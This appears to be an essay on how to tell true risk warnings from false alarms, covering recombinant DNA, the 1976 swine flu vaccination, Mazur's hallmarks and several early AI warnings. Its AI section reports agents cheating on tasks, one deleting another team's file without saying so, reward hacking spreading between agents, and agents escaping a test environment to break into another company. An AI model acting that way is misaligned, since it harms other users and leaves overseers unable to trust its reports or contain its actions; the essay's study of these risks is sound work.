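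*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting, in 1973, that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for ways to control cancer. He thought researchers should accept some risk.

In December 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules and proposed that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. This decision alone is poor evidence that the danger was not real, because members of the NIH and of EMBO, an organisation of European molecular biologists, wanted to get on with their research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the two bodies worked together to loosen the guidelines.

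The experiments are better evidence. Researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived badly in the human gut and that it was very hard to make it cause disease. NIH scientists also tested the feared mechanism directly by putting the genes of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into bacteria. Mice fed the living bacteria or injected with them did not become infected. After the rules were loosened, thousands of laboratories copied genes for decades with little special protection, providing a very large comparison group. No known epidemic has come from this work.

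The warning about routine gene copying was therefore a false alarm. Whether the warning was right about the most dangerous experiments remains undecided, because regulators kept strict limits on them and the comparison group never included them. The false alarm did fairly little harm, since the general pause lasted about seven months and Berg and the others had claimed only that the risk was possible and that they needed time to investigate it.

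### Swine flu in 1976

The swine flu case is useful even though swine flu is not a technology. The evidence about what would have happened without the precaution is unusually complete, and the precaution itself did harm.

In January 1976 flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most had an ordinary strain, but some had a pig virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13 soldiers fell seriously ill with it and one of them died. Blood tests suggested about 230 recruits had caught it. On 13 February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne warned in *The New York Times* that a pandemic might be imminent, and he learned about the virus at the base the same day.

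Officials had little time because drug companies, which grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs, had just finished the next season's supply and usually slaughtered their roosters at that point. Without the roosters, they could not make more vaccine for months (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). In March the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating the whole population, though one preferred to store the vaccine and wait. Officials argued in a memo to the health secretary that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

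About 45 million Americans received the vaccine in ten weeks that autumn, and no epidemic came. The vaccine cannot have prevented one, because the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, almost eight months before the first vaccinations, and tests on later recruits showed that the virus had disappeared. Laboratories confirmed the ordinary strain in 301 people in and around New Jersey but never found the swine virus outside the base. More than 170 million Americans and nearly everyone abroad went unvaccinated, and they stayed free of the swine virus too.

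Something else may have stopped the virus. The army kept new recruits within their own companies for two weeks and on the base for four, and Gaydos and colleagues suggest that the ordinary strain may also have outcompeted it. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* reports that each infected person in the outbreak passed the virus to 1.2 others on average. The recruits lived in crowded barracks in freezing weather, so the number was probably lower in ordinary life, and an outbreak dies out if it is below 1. Even at 1.2, a chain of infections that begins with one person has a 1/1.2, or 83%, chance of dying out by itself in the simplest model of an epidemic.

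The influenza specialist Walter Dowdle writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that in March, when the decision was made, there was no evidence either that a pandemic would come or that it would not.

The vaccine did cause harm. Doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse people, and early figures suggested it was about seven times as common among the vaccinated, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases among 45 million. Some patients died. Officials halted the programme on 16 December.

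David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control and lost his job over the vaccination program, still believed thirty years later that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. That is a strong argument for making the vaccine in March, but a weaker one for injecting it in October, after eight months without a new case. Stockpiling the vaccine would have spared people the side effects, but would have delayed protection by some weeks if the virus had come back. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne defends refusing to accept that delay.

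### Which evidence separates averted from unreal

| Warning | Measured mechanism | Unprotected comparison group | Harm before action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs destroy ozone | Yes, in the laboratory and the atmosphere | None; models take its place | Yes, the Antarctic hole | Came true in part; much worse loss averted |
| Computers fail in 2000 | Yes, in audits and tests | Yes, but flawed | A few early failures | Widespread faults probably averted; collapse a false alarm |
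| Altered bacteria spread disease | Tests failed to produce it | Yes, after the rules were relaxed | None | False alarm for routine work |
| Swine flu becomes a pandemic | Yes, but spread was weak | Yes, most of the world | About 230 infections and one death | False alarm |

Harm that occurs before anyone acts proves that a danger exists, but not that it would have grown. Swine flu had already killed a soldier when officials decided to act, but a flu outbreak can either get worse or burn out. The damage from CFCs was bound to get worse, because ozone loss increases with the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere and manufacturers were producing more CFCs every year.

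If a comparison group faced the same danger without protection, its outcome can be almost enough to show whether the harm would have happened without action. People who weren't vaccinated against swine flu in 1976 come close to being such a group, but Russia during Y2K does not, because it had fewer computers that could fail. When there is no such group, as with ozone depletion, judging the warning requires understanding the mechanism well enough to predict how much harm would have followed. A general reason to expect some harm is not enough.

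### What averted harms do to the share that came true

The ozone warning counts as true however we score averted harms, because the hole appeared. Of the four warnings, only the one about the year 2000 fault had its main harm averted, if we score the warning about malfunctions and leave out the one about collapse. The other two were false alarms. The share of warnings that came true is therefore 50% (two of four) if the averted harm counts as true, 25% (one of four) if it counts as false, and 33% (one of three) if we exclude it.

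Mazur's result of 18 true warnings out of 31 also depends on whether averted harms are counted. A threat can be real even if people prevented most of the harm, so the 18 may include such cases. The review of his book does not give their number.

| Averted harms among the 18 | Counted as true | Set aside | Counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 58% | 54% | 48% |
| 6 | 58% | 48% | 39% |
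| 9 | 58% | 41% | 29% |

For someone deciding how far to believe a new warning, the best rule is to count past warnings as true if the harm was averted and evidence shows it would otherwise have occurred. Without this evidence requirement, anyone whose prediction fails could claim that the precautions worked. Counting warnings of averted harms as false is hard to defend, since it treats their success as a failure. Excluding them creates a similar bias, because governments are more likely to act on warnings with strong evidence, so the warnings that remain tend to be weaker.

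When that evidence is incomplete, an author can count a warning as a fraction of a true one. An author who thinks there is a 70% chance that the year 2000 repairs prevented widespread faults would count that warning as 0.7. The four cases would then include 1.7 true warnings, or 43%.

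## What set true warnings apart from false alarms

Mazur followed up his 31 controversies to learn whether a newspaper reader could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he started with four guesses. He expected true warnings to come from reputable scientists working in the usual way. He expected false alarms to come more often from people who already disliked the producer, to attract more hype, and to grow out of an issue that already worried the public.

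### Who spoke to the first journalist

Mazur identified the source of a warning as whoever gave the information to the first journalist to report it. He counted the source as scientific if it was a researcher with a PhD or medical degree who worked at a recognised institution and published in a recognised journal, usually after peer review. A reader could have applied the same test when the warning appeared, because it did not involve judging whether the science was sound.

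His model of a true warning was about the X-ray machines that shoe shops used to show customers their feet inside new shoes. The scientists who gave the warning had no grudge against shoe manufacturers and relied on accepted evidence that high doses of X-rays cause cancer. His contrasting case is opposition to fluoridation. Politically active laypeople in Wisconsin objected to "rat poison" in the drinking water, and prominent opponents also distrusted big government and the aluminium industry.

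True warnings differed from false alarms most clearly in their source. Mazur found that warnings from conventional research at orthodox institutions came true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

One weakness of this result is that the hallmark of a true warning was a source in orthodox science, and Mazur also used orthodox science to judge which warnings were true. He generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, so if mainstream scientists gave a mistaken warning in 1960 and their successors still believed it, he would have scored it as a true warning from a good source. Where evidence was lacking, he adopted the regulators' view. Nobody knew whether very low doses of X-rays did any harm, but regulators wanted exposure kept as low as reasonably achievable, so he counted warnings about unnecessary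 X-rays as true. Six of the 31 cases involve X-rays or radioactive material, so this choice could have noticeably affected the result.

Scientists can also overlook dangers in their own methods, in which case knowing which sources to trust does not help, because those sources give no warning. From 1925 Harrison Martland published studies of young women in New Jersey who painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes on their tongues. Eighteen of them had died by 1931. His warning had a scientific source, came when few people worried about radiation, and was right. But Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, points out that Martland aimed it at quack remedies such as radioactive water, not at other doctors' use of X-rays. Doctors went on to use X-rays to treat infected tonsils in thousands of children, including Mazur in 1944. Decades later, researchers found that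 the treatment caused thyroid cancer.

The European Environment Agency's histories also contain true warnings from people whom Mazur's rule would treat as less credible. Lucy Deane, who was right about asbestos, was a government official. Sutcliffe (2014), in *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, draws on those histories to argue that early warnings often come from unexpected people, and asks how companies and governments could learn to act on warnings from people whose opinions they do not value. Her point is compatible with Mazur's finding, because even if outsiders are wrong most of the time, an agency that ignores them all will miss some serious harms.

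### Isolated warnings, waves of worry and Rachel Carson

Resources summarises two more of Mazur's results. Warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings hyped by sources or journalists were as likely to be true as those that received routine coverage. Mazur had expected hype to be a sign of a false alarm, so this result did not simply confirm his view. However, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed among 31 cases.

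Warnings that gain attention in isolation, when the public isn't already worried about something else, probably have more evidence behind them. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) reports that the two sides repeated much the same arguments for fifty years, but the intensity of the dispute rose and fell with larger national worries. Opposition peaked during the fear of communism in the early 1950s, around Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign in 1964, and around 1970 as the environmental movement took off. This history suggests that when people are already anxious, activists and journalists may take up a claim that would otherwise have gone nowhere.

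People can have good reason to give a warning that later proves false. The fear that fluoridated water causes cancer has not held up. A 1993 review for the US National Research Council covered more than 50 studies and found no credible evidence of a link. A widely publicised comparison of American cities had not properly adjusted for differences in age, race and sex between their populations. Yet Mazur also thinks health officials were reckless to recommend fluoridation nationwide in 1950, only five years into a planned ten-year trial, and he notes that the opponents included respectable scientists and doctors.

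The style of argument did not distinguish true warnings from false ones. In the 1950s the mostly conservative opponents of fluoridation and the mostly left-wing opponents of nuclear weapons tests made nearly the same case. Both objected that distant leaders were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones. Both said the poison would build up in the food chain, and both worried most about cancer. In 1962 Rachel Carson used all these arguments against DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring*.

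Mazur acknowledges Carson as an exception. She was right that DDT was harming wildlife, but her warning lacked both of the features that Mazur associates with true warnings. She had some scientific training, but she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her warning was also not isolated from other public concerns. Her readers remembered the false alarm about cranberries and the true one about thalidomide, and she compared pesticides with radioactive fallout throughout the book.

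### What a hallmark is worth

A hallmark changes the odds that a warning is true by an amount that depends on how much more common it is among true warnings than among false ones:

new odds = old odds × (share of true warnings with the hallmark ÷ share of false warnings with it)

Suppose that two-thirds of true warnings and one-third of false ones have a certain hallmark, so that it is twice as common among the true ones. This factor of two is invented for the example. Mazur's 18 true and 13 false warnings give starting odds of 18 to 13, or a 58% chance that a warning is true. For a warning with the hallmark, the odds double to 36 to 13:

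36 / (36 + 13) = 73%

One-third of true warnings and two-thirds of false ones lack the hallmark, so its absence is half as common among true warnings. The odds for a warning without it fall to 9 to 13:

9 / (9 + 13) = 41%

A warning with the hallmark is therefore about 1.8 times as likely to be true as one without it. Mazur reported a slightly larger gap between warnings from scientific sources and those from other sources, so the invented factor is not unreasonably large.

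If Carson's warning lacked two such hallmarks, halving the odds twice would still give it a 26% chance of being true, so its success does not show that the hallmarks are useless. This calculation assumes that the two hallmarks are independent, but they probably overlap, because activists are more likely to break a story when the public is already anxious. If they do overlap, the second hallmark adds less information, and the chance is between 26% and 41%.

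When true warnings are rare, a trait that makes a warning more likely to be true may still leave it probably false. *Warnings*, a book by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, describes people who foresaw disasters, including one who predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. In a review of the book, the professional investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) objects that thousands of equally competent people try to attract attention by warning about some company, and that the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. If only one such warning in a hundred is true, a trait that doubles the odds raises the chance to about 2%, and an investor would be right to keep ignoring most such warnings.

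Mazur's sample is also too small to measure a hallmark of this strength reliably. In 31 cases, the invented shares would mean that roughly 12 of 16 warnings with the hallmark came true, compared with 6 of 15 without it. A hallmark with no predictive value would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Mazur tested four hallmarks, and if all four were independent and had no predictive value, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one showed a gap this large. A researcher would need about 70 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

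Mazur also coded both the features and the verdicts himself. Knowing how a story ended could have influenced his coding where it was unclear who had first told the press. A stronger study would have people who did not know the outcomes code the original news reports, and then test the hallmarks on a second set of warnings. A reviewer for *Environmental Science and Policy* thought we should use Mazur's hallmarks as a guide until other evidence arrives. That seems reasonable if they only shift the estimated chance that a warning is true from 58% to around 73% or 41%, but they are not strong enough to settle a particular case.

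### The evidence inside the warning

The paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism would have done well on Mazur's main hallmark, because doctors at a London teaching hospital published it in a leading medical journal. A reader who ignored those credentials and looked at the evidence would have rated it poorly, because the evidence was thin and came from twelve children. Venning's criteria for drug reactions likewise apply to what a report contains, regardless of who wrote it.

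Each of the 28 anecdotal reports that Venning accepted on their own evidence met one of six criteria.

| Criterion | Reports | Example | Why coincidence is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again | 5 | Short sight after an antibiotic | Chance would have to strike twice at the right moment |
| The drug's known effects make the reaction likely | 8 | Water poisoning after the hormone oxytocin | Doctors had independent grounds to expect it |
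| The reaction is immediate | 5 | Collapse after a local anaesthetic | Other causes have little time to act |
| It occurs where the drug was applied | 4 | Pale skin after local use of hydrocortisone | Another cause would have to affect the same spot |
| Another form or brand of the drug already causes it | 5 | Bleeding from a brand of aspirin promoted as safe | Only the form or brand is new |
| A very rare event happens repeatedly | 1 | The same rare kidney disorder in five patients who took decayed tetracycline | Both the disorder and the exposure are unusual |

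Venning suggested that cases would also be convincing if they occurred mainly in patients on the highest doses, because a drug's real effects often increase with the dose.

These reports can't show that the criteria work, because Venning used the same criteria to judge them correct. He proposed testing the criteria on reports from 1964 to 1966 to see whether they predicted which suspicions later research would verify.

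Later evidence determined the verdicts on the 19 reports that met none of the criteria, so these reports provide a small test of whether a suspected reaction is more likely to be real if it follows from the drug's normal action. Venning used the standard labels, type A for reactions that follow from that action and type B for those unrelated to it. Later evidence verified four of the five type A suspicions, such as the one about contraceptive pills and heart attacks, but only three of the 14 type B suspicions. Type A therefore accounted for four of the seven verified reports (57%) and one of the 12 unverified ones (8%).

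That hallmark is much stronger than the invented one, but it depends on only five type A reports, and Venning assigned the types after he knew what had happened. Type A reactions also tend to affect more patients, so researchers can confirm them more easily.

Some of this reasoning also applies outside medicine. A cluster of a very rare disease is as strong evidence of harm among factory workers as among patients, and vinyl chloride was one such case.

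### Technologies that work and technologies that fail

Credentials and case reports are less useful when a warning concerns something that people have not yet built or do not yet use. In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, offers another way to examine such a warning, distinguishing harms that arise because a technology works as advertised on a large scale from those that arise because people rely on it and it doesn't work.

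Technology can cause harm whether or not it works. Apple's AirTags, small trackers for finding lost keys, worked so well that stalkers began hiding them in women's bags. Theranos, by contrast, sold blood tests that did not work, and several American states managed welfare with automated systems that hurt people in need by drawing bad conclusions from bad data that outsiders could not inspect. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter on AI, Karpf complained that its signatories had considered only the dangers of a technology that works.

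Critics often confuse warnings that a technology will do harm because it works with warnings that it doesn't work. Karpf recalls a student who argued that the data company Palantir was dangerous because its surveillance helped drones find their targets, and also that its products were poor. Both could be true of different products, but each claim needs its own evidence. People have to decide whether the strikes are right if a targeting system works, while a faulty system calls for independent audits and, at the very least, proof that it makes fewer mistakes than the system it replaces.

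Karpf's distinction is useful for judging a new warning because it makes the listener ask what the technology must be able to do, and how many people must use it, before the harm can happen. Several warnings that seemed wrong for years relied on too high an estimate of one or the other. Williams expected Second Life to attract crowds of users, which it never did, and Sharkey warned about machines that choose their own targets, which required software that armies did not yet have in 2007.

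Leaded petrol and DDT needed no such advances. Both already did what their makers promised and sold in huge quantities, so a warning about either would come true if the harmful mechanism was real. This may partly explain why warnings about chemicals seem to have a better record than warnings about digital technology, if they do.

Each further requirement lowers the chance that a harm will arrive by a given date. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a product would hurt people if it worked and became popular. If there is also a 50% chance that it will work within ten years and, if it does, a 50% chance that many people will use it by then, the chance of harm within ten years is

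0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 15%

These figures are also invented. A missing capability is often a better reason to expect a delay than a false alarm, because engineers may supply it later. But Karpf warns against assuming that today's technical limits are temporary. Cheap drones improved enormously, while Theranos's machines never did what the company had promised. Karpf did not test his distinction on a list of old warnings, so it is a promising but unproven way to tell true warnings from false alarms.

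### A drone warning and a social media warning

Miasnikov's 2004 warning about terrorist drones only partly fits Mazur's hallmarks. He was an arms-control researcher, which counts in the warning's favour, although he was assessing a threat and not reporting an observed harm. The warning appeared less than three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism dominated the news, so it was hardly isolated. With the invented factors, the first hallmark doubles the odds and the second halves them, so the chance stays at 58%.

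Miasnikov warned in the same report of drone attacks with explosives and with chemical or biological agents, and so far only the warning about explosives has come true. Mazur's hallmarks could not have separated the two claims, because both came from the same author at the same time. Asking what each attack required would have worked better. By 2016 anyone could buy a drone that could carry a grenade. To poison a city, terrorists would also have to make a suitable agent and spread it effectively, and a better drone would not solve either problem.

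The American Academy of Pediatrics, which warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, is a recognised body of doctors, but it also campaigns on behalf of children. Its warning was not isolated, because it followed several years of alarm about online predators. Researchers still disagree about whether social media causes depression, so nobody can yet say whether applying Mazur's hallmarks would have led to the right answer. The 1998 warning that internet use made people lonely and depressed is a little more informative, because it came from exactly the kind of source Mazur recommends and was probably a false alarm for most users.

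Karpf's question wouldn't have counted against the 2011 warning, because Facebook worked and large numbers of teenagers were already using it. A doctor applying Venning's criteria in 2011 would have put the warning among those that need a large population study. Depression is common, it develops slowly, and many teenagers suffer from it for other reasons, so even hundreds of case reports could not have shown that Facebook was the cause. The trials in which people cut back on social media resemble taking a patient off a suspected drug, but they have not settled the question, and fifteen years later the warning still needs a large population study.

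## Early warnings about AI, scored by the same rules

People have been warning about artificial intelligence for more than sixty years, long enough to check some of the warnings by the same rules as those about drugs or drones. Six well-known warnings concern people's attachment to chat programs, machines that take their goals too literally, criminal and military misuse, the language model GPT-2, deepfakes, and mass persuasion. These six are not a representative sample, because writers tend to remember a warning for how it turned out. Most of them contain several claims that need separate verdicts.

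### People who confide in programs

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what users typed. It understood nothing, but some users were hard to convince that it wasn't human. Weizenbaum thought this was dangerous because people might trust the judgment of a program that only seemed to understand them. He went further in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, writing that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

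In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the numbers of people were roughly

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million

0.07% × 800 million = 560,000

The first number supports Weizenbaum's warning about attachment, but the second is weak evidence for his warning about delusions. About four people in a thousand have a psychotic disorder in any year, so a product this popular would have many users with psychosis even if it never made anyone worse.

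Studies of whether chatbots make people lonelier have had mixed results. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who chose to use it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. As with social media, the loneliness may have come first. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, at least for a short time.

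Courts have dealt with a few extreme cases. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the app Replika, whose replies had encouraged him. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that he had been psychotic. In the United States, Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, took his own life in 2024. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused his death.

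The warning about attachment came true, and Weizenbaum had already seen it happen when he wrote. The warning about delusions is still undecided. Chail's case shows that a chatbot can feed a delusion, but he was not one of the "quite normal people" Weizenbaum had in mind, and nobody has established how often chatbots make healthy people delusional.

### Machines that satisfy the letter of a goal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people cannot easily interrupt a machine, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues turned this worry into a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They called one form of it "reward hacking" and gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so learns to shut its eyes.

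Programmers had seen this behaviour long before 2016. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko rated its own rules by how useful their discoveries were. One rule got a top rating by attaching its name to discoveries made by other rules.

The best current measurements come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

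Of the 20 models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Wiener's problem still exists in the best models, but the wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce it.

Researchers measured these rates in scenarios designed to reveal cheating. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day and one in 50 offers a tempting shortcut, though the true share is unknown. At the best model's rate in the test, the agent would cheat about once every six days (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.008 = 0.16 times a day). At the worst model's rate, it would cheat about 13 times a day.

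Automated monitoring can also miss cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in evaluations where nobody had prompted the agents to cheat. The institute treats the resulting figures as lower bounds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Cheating can spread when AI agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated. On a new problem, agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. Neither Wiener nor Amodei's group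 had described this kind of spread.

In July 2026 this behaviour clearly harmed outsiders. A group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The warning has come true 66 years after Wiener's article and ten years after *Concrete Problems*, or sooner if people did not recognise earlier harms of this kind.

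### Three sets of forecasts from 2018

Researchers met at Oxford in February 2017 to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published forecasts about digital, physical and political security in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, although the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* quotes one of them giving a horizon of five to ten years.

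| Area | Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Criminals impersonate people with synthetic speech | Fraudsters copied an executive's voice in 2019 | Came true | About 1 year |
| Digital | Attackers automate hacking | Hackers used an AI agent against about 30 organisations in 2025 | Came true | More than 7 years |
| Physical | Attackers use AI to automate drone attacks, including swarms of thousands | Armies use some self-guiding drones, but no such swarm has attacked | Undecided | At least 8 years |
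| Physical | Attackers make self-driving cars crash | No known case outside tests | Undecided | At least 8 years |
| Political | Governments analyse mass-collected data to watch people | Police in Xinjiang were already doing so | Came true | Below zero |
| Political | Targeted propaganda and faked videos damage public debate | Many attempts, with little measured effect | Undecided | At least 8 years |

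The digital forecasts did best. In March 2019 fraudsters used a synthetic copy of a German executive's voice to persuade the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. Automated hacking took longer, missing the five-year horizon but falling within ten years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent for an estimated 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign.

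The physical forecasts are harder to score. Armies in Ukraine have used drones that can find their own targets, but Brundage and colleagues were equally worried about terrorists and other small groups, which still mostly fly drones by hand.

The political forecast about surveillance partly described what was already happening. In the month the forecasts appeared, Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang were using a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to flag people for investigation.

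The wording also makes these forecasts hard to refute. Brundage and colleagues described attacks we are likely to see "if adequate defenses are not developed", so if an attack never came, a reader could say that defenses had prevented it. They also wrote that AI "may expand" political threats, without saying by how much. A forecast that a tenth of large frauds would involve a synthetic voice by 2023 would have been much easier to score.

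### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it first released only a small version. OpenAI described this decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, though the press called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

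The delay can't explain why so little happened, since anyone could download the full model after November, and two graduate students had trained and published their own version in August. The closest thing to an attack was an experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard student, who used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people in a survey could not tell them from real ones. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

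The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 but came true for later models. By May 2023, about four years after the warning, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites whose content came mostly from AI. Two years later it had found more than 1,200. OpenAI foresaw how the harm would happen but overestimated how useful GPT-2 would be to anyone who wanted to cause it. The mistake did little damage, because OpenAI held the full model back for only nine months.

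### Deepfakes

In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos, and warned that ordinary people could be targeted too. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron also warned of fraud, blackmail and election interference. They feared that a convincing fake might appear just before a vote, too late to be refuted.

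The warning about sexual abuse came true on a large scale. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. In a 2025 survey by the child-protection group Thorn, about 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a fake nude image of them.

Fraud came next. The 2019 voice fraud happened less than a year after Chesney and Citron published their warning. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was fake.

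The election warning has fared worse. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, which he won. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive.

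The claim that deepfakes will swing elections remains undecided, because a small effect could change the result of a close election without anyone noticing. The evidence so far leans against the claim.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Deeptrace's count of videos suggests that sexual deepfakes are a bigger problem than political ones, but incident databases might give the opposite impression. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from two public databases and found 95 cases of political manipulation but only 46 of sexualisation.

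The databases define an incident as a single event that somebody has reported, so a fake video of a president and an app that thousands of people have used to make fake nude pictures may each get one entry. Reporting is also uneven, because journalists write about presidents and many victims of sexual deepfakes tell nobody. Li and colleagues warn that sensational subjects may be overreported and that harms which build up slowly are unlikely to appear at all. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst case. Their figures, such as the 198 incidents that involved malicious use, are a good guide to which kinds of harm occur but not to how common each kind is.

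A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of users or tasks. Suppose reports of misbehaving agents rise from 100 to 300 in a year, while the number of tasks agents perform rises from 1 million to 10 million. Reports tripled, but the rate fell from 100 per million tasks to 30. If users also became twice as likely to report a problem, the actual rate of misbehavior fell even further.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. The site labels them "Reports, not verified events" and uses a language model to sort them. It classes 217 as reward hacking, and rates the harm as negligible in 41% of all reports and severe in 3.4%. These percentages don't describe AI agents in general, because few people post about an agent that did its job.

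### Persuading one person and persuading a country

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to very strange outcomes. The results of two experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether he was right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in text conversations about British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Talking to a debater moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and talking to a chatbot moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate test, where people could donate from a £1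 bonus, a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The chatbots seem to have won mainly by producing more text. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People's opinions shifted more in conversations that contained more factual claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

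For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for their own purposes. Over eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved support by 21 points.

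The results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a persuasive conversation changes a person's mind, while Velez and colleagues found that such conversations seldom happen by themselves. Even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the message. Those who did usually got a brief mention in a conversation about something else. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

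Suppose that one voter in 20 has an openly persuasive conversation just before an election, and that all of these conversations push in the same direction. The average change would be

0.05 × 21 = about 1 point

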